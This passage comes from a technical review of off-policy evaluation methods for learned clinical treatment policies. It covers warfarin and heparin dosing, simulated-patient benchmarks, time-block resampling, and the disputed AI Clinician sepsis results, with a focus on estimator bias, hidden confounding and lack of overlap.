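The adversary's advantage was largest and most consistent with IPS, which suggests that it works by limiting how far a policy can exploit small propensities. A policy trained to maximise IPS can raise its estimate by favouring recorded treatments that succeeded and had small propensities, even if nothing about the patients justifies the choice. The adversary raises the propensities of these recorded successes, which shrinks their weights. SNIPS already limits such exploitation, so the adversary has less to correct. *Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a study of sepsis records, describes the reverse problem, in which a policy minimises its estimated loss by never choosing what the physicians chose.

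Choudhary also interprets the adversary as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting chance patterns. Regularisation can improve a policy even if the adversary does not find a realistic worst case. It also favours usual practice, which was a good guide here because the PHARMA formulas came from the same collection of patients as the test. Where usual practice is poor, regularisation could limit how much a policy improves.

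The article also doesn't compare its policies with giving every patient the same dose. In one of Choudhary's test sets, 300 patients needed a low dose, 543 a medium dose and 127 a high dose, so giving everyone the medium dose would have been right 56% of the time. With three doses and the LR prescriber, none of the policies trained with IPS reached 56%, including the adversarial one at 51.5%. The policies trained with SNIPS beat it by four or five points. The consortium that collected the warfarin data did make such a comparison, using a fixed dose of 35 mg a week. A chart in the Sanger Institute's *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin Dosing?* (2009) shows that the fixed dose was not within 20% of the right amount for any patient who needed a low or high dose. A learned policy should at least do better than a fixed dose, which is a crude way to treat patients.

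### Heparin, where nobody knows the answer

The heparin test uses the doses that clinicians chose. Heparin acts quickly, and staff check its effect with the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), a blood test that measures how long a sample takes to clot. Wu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the aPTT was between 60 and 100 seconds six hours after the infusion began, and 0 otherwise. They sorted the starting doses into three levels, with reported cut-offs of 10 and 15 mg a week. This appears to be a mistake carried over from warfarin, since hospitals set heparin infusions by the hour.

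They started with 4,761 adults in MIMIC-III who had received heparin. Of these, 2,981 had an aPTT result at six hours, 2,136 of those had complete features, and 1,378 remained after they excluded patients transferred from other hospitals. Excluding patients without a six-hour aPTT could bias the results, because whether a patient had the test depends on what happened after the dose. If a doctor stopped an infusion early because of bleeding and ordered no six-hour test, the patient would be excluded, and the dose that caused the bleeding would look safer than it was.

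The learned policies had estimated success rates between 0.295 and 0.337, and according to Choudhary the clinicians' rate was 0.27. The ensemble's gain over a single network was 2.2 points with IPS and 1.6 with SNIPS, smaller than the standard deviations across runs, which were 3.0 to 4.6 points. With about 413 patients in each test set, the standard error of a success rate near 0.27 would be 2.2 points even if all patients counted equally, and weighting makes it larger. The heparin results therefore do not show that the ensemble or the adversary improves on one network.

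The comparison with the clinicians has a more basic weakness, because Wu and colleagues had to evaluate the policies with SNIPS, one of the methods under test. Learning and evaluation both rely on estimated propensities, so they can share errors. For example, suppose the networks underestimate how often clinicians give a high dose to a group of patients who respond well to it. Those who received it get too much weight in training, which pushes the policy toward the high dose, and too much weight in the test set, which makes the policy look better than it is.

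Wu and colleagues defend this choice by citing *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2020), which found that SNIPS estimates had an average correlation of 0.968 with the true reward. That figure comes from synthetic problems with exactly known propensities. Estimates can also correlate highly with the true reward and still all be too high.

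Zenati and colleagues add two checks to SNIPS. They reject an estimate if its effective sample size is below 1% of the records, and they accept a policy only if a statistical test shows that it beats the logging policy. In a simulation with 2,000 policies close to the logging policy, this procedure never accepted a worse policy and missed 10 better ones. With 2,000 policies close to the best possible one, it wrongly accepted 6 and missed 1. Wu and colleagues report neither an effective sample size nor a significance test for heparin. In their own warfarin tests, SNIPS with ten networks had errors of 7.8 to 15.3, and if those are percentage points, they are several times larger than the heparin gains. Some of the error would cancel when two policies are compared on the same patients, but it is not possible to tell how much from the heparin data.

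Hidden confounding is also possible. The networks' 11 input features included age, weight, kidney function and a severity score, but not the patient's aPTT before treatment or any sign of recent bleeding, either of which could have influenced the dose. The simulated warfarin prescribers used only recorded features, so those tests cannot show how well the methods perform when there is hidden confounding.

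### Strengths and stated limits

The design has several strengths. Wu and colleagues used public data and had their networks estimate the propensities even where the true ones were available. They tested both methods with two estimators and two prescribers, and they reported the comparisons in which the ensemble did worse. They also learned the heparin policies on one set of patients and evaluated them on another, which avoids the most obvious source of optimistic bias.

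They suggest adding doubly robust estimators to the framework, using records from several institutions, where practice and patients differ, and making more use of individual characteristics, such as comprehensive genetic information. Their list does not include hidden confounding, the lack of overlap under PHARMA or the untested intervals. The intervals would be the easiest of these to address, since the warfarin data already contain the correct doses. Repeating the simulation a few hundred times with a prescriber who gives each dose some of the time would show how often the intervals contain the true value.

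## Tests on simulated patients

Wu and colleagues could check their warfarin estimates because the dataset listed the dose that suited each patient. No dataset lists how a sepsis patient would have fared under every possible course of treatment, so researchers who want to check estimates for a sequence of decisions have to simulate the patients. A simulator is a program that stores a patient's condition, accepts a treatment and produces the next condition by rules that its designers wrote. A typical test goes as follows:

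1. Let a simulated clinician treat thousands of patients, and save the records.
2. Use only these records to estimate the value of a target policy.
3. Run the target policy on new simulated patients and average their rewards, which gives the true value. In a small simulator, calculate this value exactly.
4. Compare the estimate with the true value.

Nobody can carry out step 3 with hospital records. Step 4 can measure either the size of the error or how well the estimates rank several policies. An estimator that overstates every policy's survival rate by 10 percentage points ranks them perfectly, so it can pick the best candidate. But it would mislead a hospital that compared this candidate's estimate with the survival rate under current care, which the hospital knows from its patients' actual outcomes.

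### Ranking policies for sepsis

An analyst who trains a policy has to choose settings such as the size of the neural network and the length of training. Each combination produces a different policy, and the analyst must pick one without trying any of them on patients. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested which estimators work well for making this choice.

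Tang and Wiens used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states, which combine diabetes status with levels of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step a policy can give any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, which makes eight options. Patients go home once all four measurements are normal and all treatments have stopped, and they die if three or more measurements are abnormal. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death. The simulated clinician picked among the eight options at random for up to 20 steps. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients, estimated the policies' values on another 10,000, and calculated the true values exactly. They repeated the experiment ten times.

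The table gives the average rank correlation between estimated and true values, which is 1 when the two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Estimator | Rank correlation | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | Estimates closest to the true values |
| WIS | 0.74 | Good policies scored anywhere from −1 to 1 |
| Simulation in a fitted model | 0.66 | Nearly all estimates close to 0, and too low |
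| WDR, using FQE's predictions | 0.64 | Sometimes chose a policy more than 0.5 below the best |

On this scale, a shortfall of 0.5 means 25 fewer survivors per 100 patients, if every stay ends in survival or death. The learning algorithm's own predictions of each policy's value were much worse than the estimates from any of the four estimators, with a correlation below 0.3.

WDR probably did worse than both of the methods it combines because of its weights. A clinician who chooses at random matches a policy's treatment one time in eight, so after four steps only about two of 10,000 patients would have matched at every step. Tang and Wiens kept the other patients in the calculation by "softening" each policy, which means giving its preferred treatment a probability of 99% and sharing the last 1% among the other treatments. The weights still varied enormously, and WDR added their noise to FQE's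 predictions, which were already good.

For all four methods, the five policies with the highest estimates nearly always included one about as good as the best of the 96. A hospital could therefore use any of the methods to choose five policies for further study, but it would need other evidence to find the best of the five.

FQE is slow because it needs a new chain of models for every policy. Tang and Wiens therefore used WIS to narrow the 96 policies to 24 and applied FQE only to those. The combined method chose policies as good as those FQE chose alone, or slightly better, with roughly a quarter of the computation. It did less well with only 500 evaluation patients, probably because WIS was too noisy to narrow the policies reliably.

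The random clinician makes the test easier for FQE than hospital records would, because all eight options appear often in the data. When Tang and Wiens used a near-optimal clinician who chose at random only 10% of the time, the policies selected were slightly worse.

### Longer courses of treatment

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares seven estimators on simulated courses of 4 to 64 decisions, with 500 datasets for each setting. Many hospital stays involve more than 20 decisions. The simulated subjects are families in a simplified home-visiting programme, but the statistical problem is the same as for patients. Each family has one of five levels of functioning, and a counsellor decides at every step whether to add a visit, which makes improvement more likely but has a cost. In the records, the probability of a visit ranges from 60% for the neediest families to 20%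 for those doing best. The target policy raises it to 90% for the two neediest levels and lowers it to 10% for the others.

| Estimator | Typical error, 2,000 families and 16 steps | Typical error as a share of the true value, 500 families and 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.11 | 3% |
| Marginal importance sampling | 0.21 | 13% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.34 | 21% |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 124% |
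| WIS | 0.46 | 29% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.60 | 206% |
| Importance sampling | 1.56 | 285% |

Marginal importance sampling uses a single ratio for each state instead of a product of ratios. The methods that use the product without normalising it break down at 64 steps. The variance of this product grows by a factor of about 1.43 with each step, from 2.8 after 4 steps to 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64.

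This growth may not be visible in the data. When the survey estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated courses, the estimate was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance can only rise. The courses with the largest weights are so rare that they do not appear even among 100,000 records. The effective sample size can therefore look too high for long stays, for the same reason that it failed to reveal the missing frail patients in the earlier example.

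The direct method has an advantage here because, with only five levels and two choices, it can estimate every transition by counting, so its model has the right form. The survey also tested a wrong outcome model, using 500 families and 16 steps. The direct method's typical error rose from 0.21 to 0.41, and most of it was bias. The doubly robust estimator had a larger error of 0.78 with the same wrong model, even though its propensities were correct.

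The doubly robust estimator's error roughly halves each time the number of families quadruples, while the direct method's bias stays the same. On these figures, the doubly robust estimator would become the more accurate of the two at a little over 2,000 families. In a smaller cohort, the direct method can be the better choice even if its model is somewhat wrong.

Wrong propensities caused far larger errors in per-decision importance sampling, which relies on weights alone. It overestimated the policy's value by 79 on average, although the total reward over 16 steps could not exceed 16. With correct propensities, its average error was −0.06. This is a reason to distrust unnormalised weights over many steps, even when the propensity model seems reasonable.

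### When nobody can see the disease

In both of these simulators, the records show everything that determines what happens next. In the simulator from *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024), each patient has a hidden disease state, and different states can cause similar symptoms. A policy chooses among 16 treatments, each of which works only in some states, until the patient recovers or the time runs out. The program generates its diseases at random, and the paper uses eight of them.

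The records imitate a sequential randomised trial, in which patients are randomised again at each decision. Treatments with better average results were more likely to be chosen. For each disease, Hargrave and colleagues trained policies with seven learning algorithms on 131,072 patients. They then ran every policy on 1,000 new patients to measure its true value, and applied five estimators to another 131,072 records.

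The table shows typical errors for five of the algorithms. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded treatments. TD3+BC is trained to increase rewards while staying close to those treatments. The other three learn Q-values, and two of these, implicit and conservative Q-learning, include safeguards against overrating treatments with little data. The last row gives the true values for one of the eight diseases, for scale.

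| Estimator | Behavioural cloning | TD3+BC | Implicit Q-learning | Deep Q-network | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 81.0 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| WIS | 2.3 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 2.3 | 112.8 | 38.3 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Per-decision WIS | 6.7 | 46.3 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Direct method | 12.3 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 106.4 |
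| True value, one disease | 24.4 | 71.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |

The estimators were accurate only for behavioural cloning and AWAC, whose policies stayed close to the treatments chosen in the trial. For the other four algorithms in the table, the only ones that beat the simulated standard of care, the errors ranged from 11 to 113. The estimates were therefore least reliable for the policies that a hospital would most want to know about, even though the simulated trial had about 46 times as many patients as the largest real trial of this kind, which had 2,876.

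Hargrave and colleagues regard their results as a ceiling on how well these methods could work in practice, because real care is harder than the simulation. Their argument is strong for the amount of data and the randomised treatment. But the policies they evaluated departed sharply from the records, whereas a hospital can restrict itself to policies close to its usual practice. They also acknowledge that other simulator settings might give more consistent estimates. Their table gives the size of the errors, so it doesn't show whether WIS, for example, would have ranked the policies correctly.

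The source of the records also affected what the algorithms learned. Hargrave and colleagues trained policies for one disease on records from the simulated standard of care, where treatments vary less than in the trial. The true value of the deep Q-network's policy fell from 77 to −60, and that of conservative Q-learning from 79 to 54. Only conservative Q-learning and TD3+BC still did better than the care they had learned from.

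### Measurements in the wrong time slot

Real clinicians act at irregular times, but most analysts group the records into equal time blocks. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, by Frost, Vaidya and Harris, reviews 50 studies that learned treatment policies from health records, 43 of which used data regrouped this way.

An analyst who groups records into time blocks must decide which measurements count as the reason for a treatment. Suppose the blocks run from 4:00 to 8:00 and from 8:00 to 12:00, a patient's glucose is high at 9:50, and a nurse raises the insulin rate at 10:04. The analyst could pair the insulin with the average glucose of its own block, but that average includes readings taken after 10:04, which the insulin may already have lowered. Analysts usually avoid this by pairing the insulin with the readings from the previous block.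 The high reading at 9:50 is then treated as if it came after the dose, so raising the insulin appears to have led to high glucose.

Frost and colleagues looked for this reversal in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, using the previous-block method. Staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading 39,342 times, with a median delay of 14 minutes. Because the delay was so short, both events usually fell in the same block. More than 70% of the pairs of readings and adjustments were reversed, and the share grew as the blocks became longer. Averaging also hides dangerous readings. A reading of 3 mmol/L, which is too low, and one of 13, which is too high, average to a normal 8.

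To find out how much this matters, the researchers used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. They simulated 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. A policy sets the insulin infusion rate over 48 hours. The researchers changed the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. They generated 10 million steps of training data by having a moderately good computer policy make the clinician's decisions.

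They trained behavioural cloning, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning on several versions of these data, with 50 training runs for each combination. One version kept the original timing, another treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, and two grouped the data into blocks of two or four hours. They then ran the policies on virtual patients not used in training.

- Implicit and conservative Q-learning did best with the original timing, where both clearly beat the simulated clinician.
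- Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing.
- Ten-minute steps gave results between these extremes, and only implicit Q-learning improved on the clinician, by a modest amount.

With the original timing or ten-minute steps, FQE's estimates were close to the policies' true performance. But with two- and four-hour blocks, it predicted performance 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's for policies that only matched the clinician or did worse. The researchers ran FQE on data that they had grouped in the same way as the training data. If grouping makes a harmful dose look beneficial, the learning algorithm chooses that dose and FQE then gives it a high value. Evaluating the policies on a separate group of patients would not help if the analyst also grouped their records into blocks.

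The researchers recommend keeping the original intervals and discounting future rewards by the actual elapsed time. In the training target, r + γ^Δt V(s′), Δt is the time until the next decision. An analyst could also evaluate a policy trained on blocks by running FQE on data with the original timing, but the researchers did not test whether this exposes the problem.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours. Its results varied with the learning setup, but the best and most stable policies used one- or two-hour blocks and a fixed model of the clinicians' behaviour. The diabetes study also favoured finer timing, but the sepsis evidence is weaker because it judged policies by off-policy estimates rather than patients' true outcomes. Shorter blocks also make any method that multiplies weights at every step harder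 to use, because they increase the number of steps. Three days contain 18 four-hour blocks but 72 one-hour blocks, more than the longest course in the home-visiting simulation.

### Why the findings on fitted Q-evaluation differ

FQE ranked sepsis policies better than any other method that Tang and Wiens tried, and they report that Fu and colleagues found the same in a separate benchmark of continuous control tasks. The direct method that ranked first in the home-visiting simulation is the same calculation as FQE with a table of counts. But FQE was badly wrong on grouped data in the diabetes study, and the direct method had the largest errors for the two best policies in EpiCare.

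The EpiCare result is not direct evidence against FQE, because Hargrave and colleagues used a simpler regression of returns at each step instead of FQE. The other results are compatible given the differences in the data FQE received. In the sepsis and home-visiting simulators, the recorded state contained everything that affected the next step, and every relevant treatment appeared often. In the diabetes study, FQE was accurate when the timing was right and far too optimistic when the timing was wrong. FQE learns from the sequence of states and treatments that the analyst prepares, so its accuracy depends on the quality of that sequence.

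WIS is unlikely to reveal the problem either, because grouping also distorts the states and treatments from which it calculates its weights.

### What the simulators leave out

Simulated patients are simpler than real ones. Tang and Wiens note that their sepsis test has perfect measurements, no missing data and short stays, among other differences. Hargrave and colleagues built EpiCare to move in discrete steps, as the sepsis simulator does, so neither can show the harm from grouping irregularly timed decisions into fixed time blocks. The diabetes simulator varies the timing, but at random. Hospital staff check patients more often when they are worried, so the timing of real records carries information about how ill the patient is.

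The most serious omission from these tests is hidden confounding. The sepsis clinician chose at random, the family counsellor considered only the recorded level of functioning, and the diabetes policy set doses from measurements in the dataset. EpiCare has a hidden disease state, but its trial assigned treatments without regard to it, so it could not influence both treatment and outcome. All the errors above therefore occurred without any unmeasured confounding.

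These comparisons therefore cannot show which estimator would do best on records from clinicians who act on things they do not write down. FQE's good results do not mean it would be accurate on such records, as the hidden-severity example showed. Namkoong and colleagues added a hidden cause to a sepsis simulator, but only at the first decision, and they chose its strength themselves.

EpiCare already contains most of what a fuller test would need. Its built-in "oracle" policy chooses treatments using the hidden disease state. Researchers could simulate a clinician who recognises this state in, say, 20% or 50% of patients, leave the state out of the records, and measure how each estimator's error grows. This would show how much unrecorded knowledge an estimator can tolerate, but not how much real clinicians have.

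## Sepsis records: the AI Clinician and its re-analyses

Researchers can check an estimate of a policy's value by running the policy in a simulator, but they can't do this with hospital records. The best-known attempt to evaluate a policy from such records is the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for adults with sepsis. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the system's policy had a higher value than the clinicians' own, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. Other researchers disputed both findings.

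### How the system chose doses

Komorowski and colleagues took 17,083 patients from MIMIC-III and divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks, with 48 variables for each block. A clustering algorithm assigned every block to one of 750 patient states. Fluids and vasopressors had five dose levels each, which made 25 combinations. The policy then came from three steps:

1. Count how often each dose combination in each state led to each next state, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
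2. Give a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and discount it by 1% per step.
3. Find the combination in each state with the highest expected reward, assuming the best choices at every later step.

The resulting policy assigns one combination to each state. In a second database, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients there received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

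### Picking one policy out of 500

Komorowski and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times, each time training on a random 80% of the patients and using WIS to evaluate the policy on the other 20%, or 3,417 patients. They also softened each policy, as Tang and Wiens later did, by giving its preferred combination 99% of the probability. If the other 24 combinations share the remaining 1% equally, one departure from the policy makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, so patients with a departure stay in the calculation but hardly affect it.

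The AI Clinician's developers bootstrapped each policy's estimated value and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. After a few models, the best lower bound exceeded the 95% upper bound for the highest-valued clinicians' policy. They describe this advantage as guaranteed within the accepted risk.

The 95% guarantee does not hold for a policy chosen for having the highest bound. Even if the bootstrap worked perfectly, a 95% lower bound would be too high for about 25 of 500 policies, and choosing the highest bound favours those policies. The highest bound also never falls as more policies are added, even if the new ones are no better. Comparing it with the highest estimate of the clinicians' value offsets this only in part, because that estimate uses all the patients and varies less. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) replicates the AI Clinician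 and again takes the best of 500 policies on the test set as its target policy.

Another check in the 2018 paper shows how much the result depended on the clustering. Komorowski and colleagues kept the policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' behaviour from 500 different clusterings. The policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of them, so about a third did not support the claim that the policy outperformed the clinicians.

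### The second database

The outside validation avoids the selection problem, because Komorowski and colleagues had already chosen the policy. They used 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals from a database run by Philips. The database did not record 90-day survival, so the reward depended on whether the patient died in hospital. Across 2,000 bootstrap resamples, the median value was 56.9 for the clinicians (interquartile range 54.7 to 58.8) and 84.5 for the AI policy (84.3 to 87.7).

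These values are easier to judge as death rates. A 72-hour record has 18 steps, and discounting reduces a survivor's reward to 84.3 by the last step. Hospital mortality was 16.4%, so current care should have a value of (0.836 − 0.164) × 84.3 = 56.6, close to the reported 56.9. If nobody died, the value would be 84.3 for stays of 18 steps and a few points more for somewhat shorter stays. The AI policy's value of 84.5 therefore implies that better doses of two treatments would prevent almost every death.

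The quartiles suggest how such an estimate could arise. A survivor's reward is worth 84.3 after 18 steps, 85.1 after 17 and 86.0 after 16. The AI policy's lower quartile was exactly 84.3. Komorowski and colleagues repeated the evaluation with slow laboratory results delayed by four hours, because the policy might have used results that clinicians had not yet seen. The median and lower quartile were then 85.1, and the upper quartile was 86.0. An average over many patients with different stays and outcomes would be unlikely to keep landing on these values. In many resamples, a single survivor, or several with stays of the same length, probably held nearly all the weight. The article gives neither the weights nor an effective sample size, so this is an inference from the published figures. If this is right, the interquartile range is narrow because very few patients received treatment that matched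 the AI policy.

### Fewer deaths when doctors and policy agreed

The other line of evidence compares each patient's doses with the policy's recommendations, without importance weights. Komorowski and colleagues plotted mortality against the average difference between the two. Mortality was lowest where the difference was near zero and rose as patients received more or less than the policy recommended. Vasopressor doses were very close to the recommendation 58% of the time, and fluid doses 36% of the time.

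Much of this agreement concerned patients who needed little treatment. Clinicians gave no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the policy recommended none 70% of the time. They must therefore have agreed on no vasopressor at least 53% of the time, which is nearly all of the 58%. Patients not on vasopressors are generally less ill, so their low mortality is not evidence that the policy chooses good doses.

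Severity alone can produce the whole curve, as in this invented example. Suppose a drug has no effect on anyone, and doctors give more of it to sicker patients. One policy gives nobody the drug, and another gives 0.4 units to every patient except the mildly ill.

| Patients | Dose from doctors | Deaths | Difference from "no drug" | Difference from "0.4 units if not mild" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mildly ill | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
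| 100 severely ill | 0.2 | 30% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 100 critically ill | 0.6 | 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 |

Both policies appear to save lives when doctors follow them. The curve for the "0.4 units" policy is even V-shaped, with more deaths on either side of zero, although no dose of the drug makes any difference.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, make the same objection, noting that a patient who received extra fluid may already have been sicker. They also found that the curves differed between databases. Receiving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the policy recommended nearly doubled mortality in MIMIC-III but had no apparent effect in the Philips data. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reply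 that the MIMIC-III test set was much smaller and its curves noisier. They add that clinical research has not settled whether restricting fluids is harmful.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also identify a flaw that the critics had missed. The original plot averages the differences for each patient, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. Their new plot adds up the absolute differences, which removes the cancellation, but the total tends to grow with the length of the stay and the amount of treatment, both of which are related to severity. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports lower mortality when clinicians' doses were close to those of its own model, which differences in severity could also explain.

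### What the re-analyses found

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal), had studied the same kind of problem in May 2018, before the AI Clinician paper appeared. They learned their own policies on MIMIC-III rather than re-running the AI Clinician, and, as described earlier, these policies changed considerably with the clustering. The AI Clinician's 500 candidates also came from different clusterings, so they may have disagreed with one another. A higher lower bound for one candidate is weak evidence of which of two conflicting doses is better for a particular patient.

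In the original paper, Komorowski and colleagues also evaluated a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors, and for most of the 500 models its estimated value was higher than the clinicians'. Jeter and colleagues began by asking how it could be better, on average, to leave patients with sepsis untreated. They attributed the result to patients who die despite good care. Those deaths lower the clinicians' value but have almost no effect on the estimated value of a policy that would have treated the patients differently, because its weights for them are close to zero.

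They also incorrectly describe importance sampling as part of the system's training, when the AI Clinician learned from transition counts. But WIS determined which of the 500 policies was selected, so the bias could still have affected the final recommendations.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agree that WIS evaluates the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI policy does not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. They add that the clinicians' policy is closer to zero-drug than the AI policy is, yet has the lowest value of the three.

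The concern remains. A policy benefits from the bias if it disagrees with clinicians more often about the sickest patients than about the others, whether it recommends more drugs or fewer. The clinicians' own value cannot benefit from it, because that value includes every patient.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system before its code was available. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and one-hour instead of four-hour time blocks. Mortality in this group was 40%, which corresponds to a clinicians' value of roughly 15 to 20. Their best AI policy had an estimated value of 40, or roughly 30% mortality. Yet for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for hours, it suggested no treatment.

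Komorowski and colleagues reasonably object that a different model on a small part of the data cannot show whether their results are reproducible, and that a cohort in which everyone received both treatments excludes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start treatment. They call the patient a cherry-picked example, and note that the doctors themselves had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. They suggest that some external factor probably explains this. If so, it is a case of hidden confounding, because the records don't include the doctors' reasons.

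To check their model's transition counts, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.5 steps, compared with 14.4. The counts came from patients treated under that same policy, so a close match was expected. The check does not show whether the model is accurate for the AI policy, which often chooses doses that clinicians seldom gave.

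They also report that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time. They present this as evidence of safety, and it does show that the policy mostly avoids untried doses. It is less reassuring for evaluation, because clinicians had chosen the recommended dose no more than 5% of the time in the other 237 states. If a patient passes through three states where the figure is exactly 5%, the chance that the clinicians' doses match the policy in all three is 1 in 8,000.

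The reply defends the bootstrap as "safe enough in high risk applications such as healthcare", although Hanna and colleagues, whom it cites, call bootstrap bounds only "semi-safe". The two sides are closer on clinical use. Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needs prospective testing. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes that testing as under way.

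### Why withholding treatment could score well

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) argue in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could receive a very high estimated value. Doctors rarely leave such patients untreated, so hardly any records would match the policy, and most of the deaths would drop out of the calculation.

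Suppose a hospital has 800 stable patients, of whom 5% die, and 200 critical patients, all treated, of whom 60% die. The target policy follows usual practice for the stable patients but leaves the critical patients untreated, and 90% of them would die. The reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, without discounting.

| | Survival | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Current care | 84% | 68 |
| Withholding policy, true result | 78% | 56 |
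| Withholding policy, importance sampling | – | 72 |
| Withholding policy, WIS | 95% | 90 |

WIS drops the critical patients, so its estimate reflects only the survival of the stable ones. Ordinary importance sampling counts each critical patient as zero, halfway between survival and death, which is better than their actual average of −20. Both methods therefore give a higher value to a policy that would cause 60 more deaths per 1,000 patients. The cause is a lack of overlap, which a bootstrap cannot reveal.

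Nanayakkara and colleagues present this as an argument and do not test it on data. It may be limited, because clinicians in their records gave vasopressors only about 40% of the time in the hours before death, and less often in the last ten hours. A policy that withheld only vasopressors would therefore match the treatment of many dying patients at those steps, and their deaths could lower its estimate. The argument is strongest for a policy that also withholds fluids. Nanayakkara and colleagues calculated off-policy estimates but put them in the supplement, and relied mainly on medical knowledge to judge whether the policy was reasonable.

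### Decisions to stop treatment

The drop in vasopressors before death partly reflects decisions by families and doctors to stop life-sustaining treatment. These decisions affect both treatment and outcome, but Nanayakkara and colleagues could not identify them in their training data. An algorithm trained on such data may learn that dying patients receive less vasopressor, or that receiving less causes death.

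Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such patients from the AI Clinician's data by removing anyone who had received vasopressors, had stopped them by the end of data collection and died within 24 hours. This rule depends on the outcome, so it can introduce its own bias. If doctors stopped vasopressors too early, the rule would remove the patients who soon died and keep those who survived, which would make stopping early look safer than it is.

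Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested whether policies have learned these end-of-life patterns. They trained two policies on MIMIC-III. One imitates clinicians and takes the patient's earlier doses as input. The other uses only the patient's condition and learns from rewards, with a penalty against overestimating the value of unfamiliar doses. FQE gave them similar values, 65.3 for the imitation policy and 63.4 for the reward-trained one.

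Ren and Liao then altered the patients' records to see how the recommended doses changed. When they raised lactate, which guidelines treat as a reason to step up care, the imitator's doses fell by about 15% before partly recovering, while the other policy's rose by about 10%. In another test, they lowered blood pressure alone or together with a rising heart rate and lactate. The other policy raised vasopressors more steeply when all three signs worsened, but the imitator responded almost identically in both cases. On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, the imitator recommended less vasopressor when all three worsened than when only blood pressure fell.

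These audits need no importance weights and can expose a dangerous recommendation that FQE misses, but they measure agreement with guidelines, not whether patients would survive. Changing lactate while holding everything else fixed can also create patients unlike any real ones. The lactate test combines fluids and vasopressors into one measure, so it cannot show that the imitator reduced vasopressors in particular, as the abstract states. Ren and Liao's training gave up to 21 times more weight to matching clinicians' doses when patients were receiving treatment. That alone could have made the second policy more willing to treat, so passing the audit does not show that it had learned what causes recovery.

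The test on MIMIC-IV is also less independent than it appears, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital and cover overlapping years (2001 to 2012 and 2008 to 2019).

### Newer studies with the same estimators

Recent studies still use the methods that the AI Clinician made familiar. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) applied WIS to 6,928 held-out MIMIC-IV patients and drew 10,000 bootstrap samples. More resamples make the ends of the interval more stable, but they do not add patients whose treatment matched the policy.

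*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses a doubly robust estimator and FQE on MIMIC-III, with intervals from 500 bootstrap resamples of whole patients. It does not refit the models in each resample, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from fitting them, especially for FQE.

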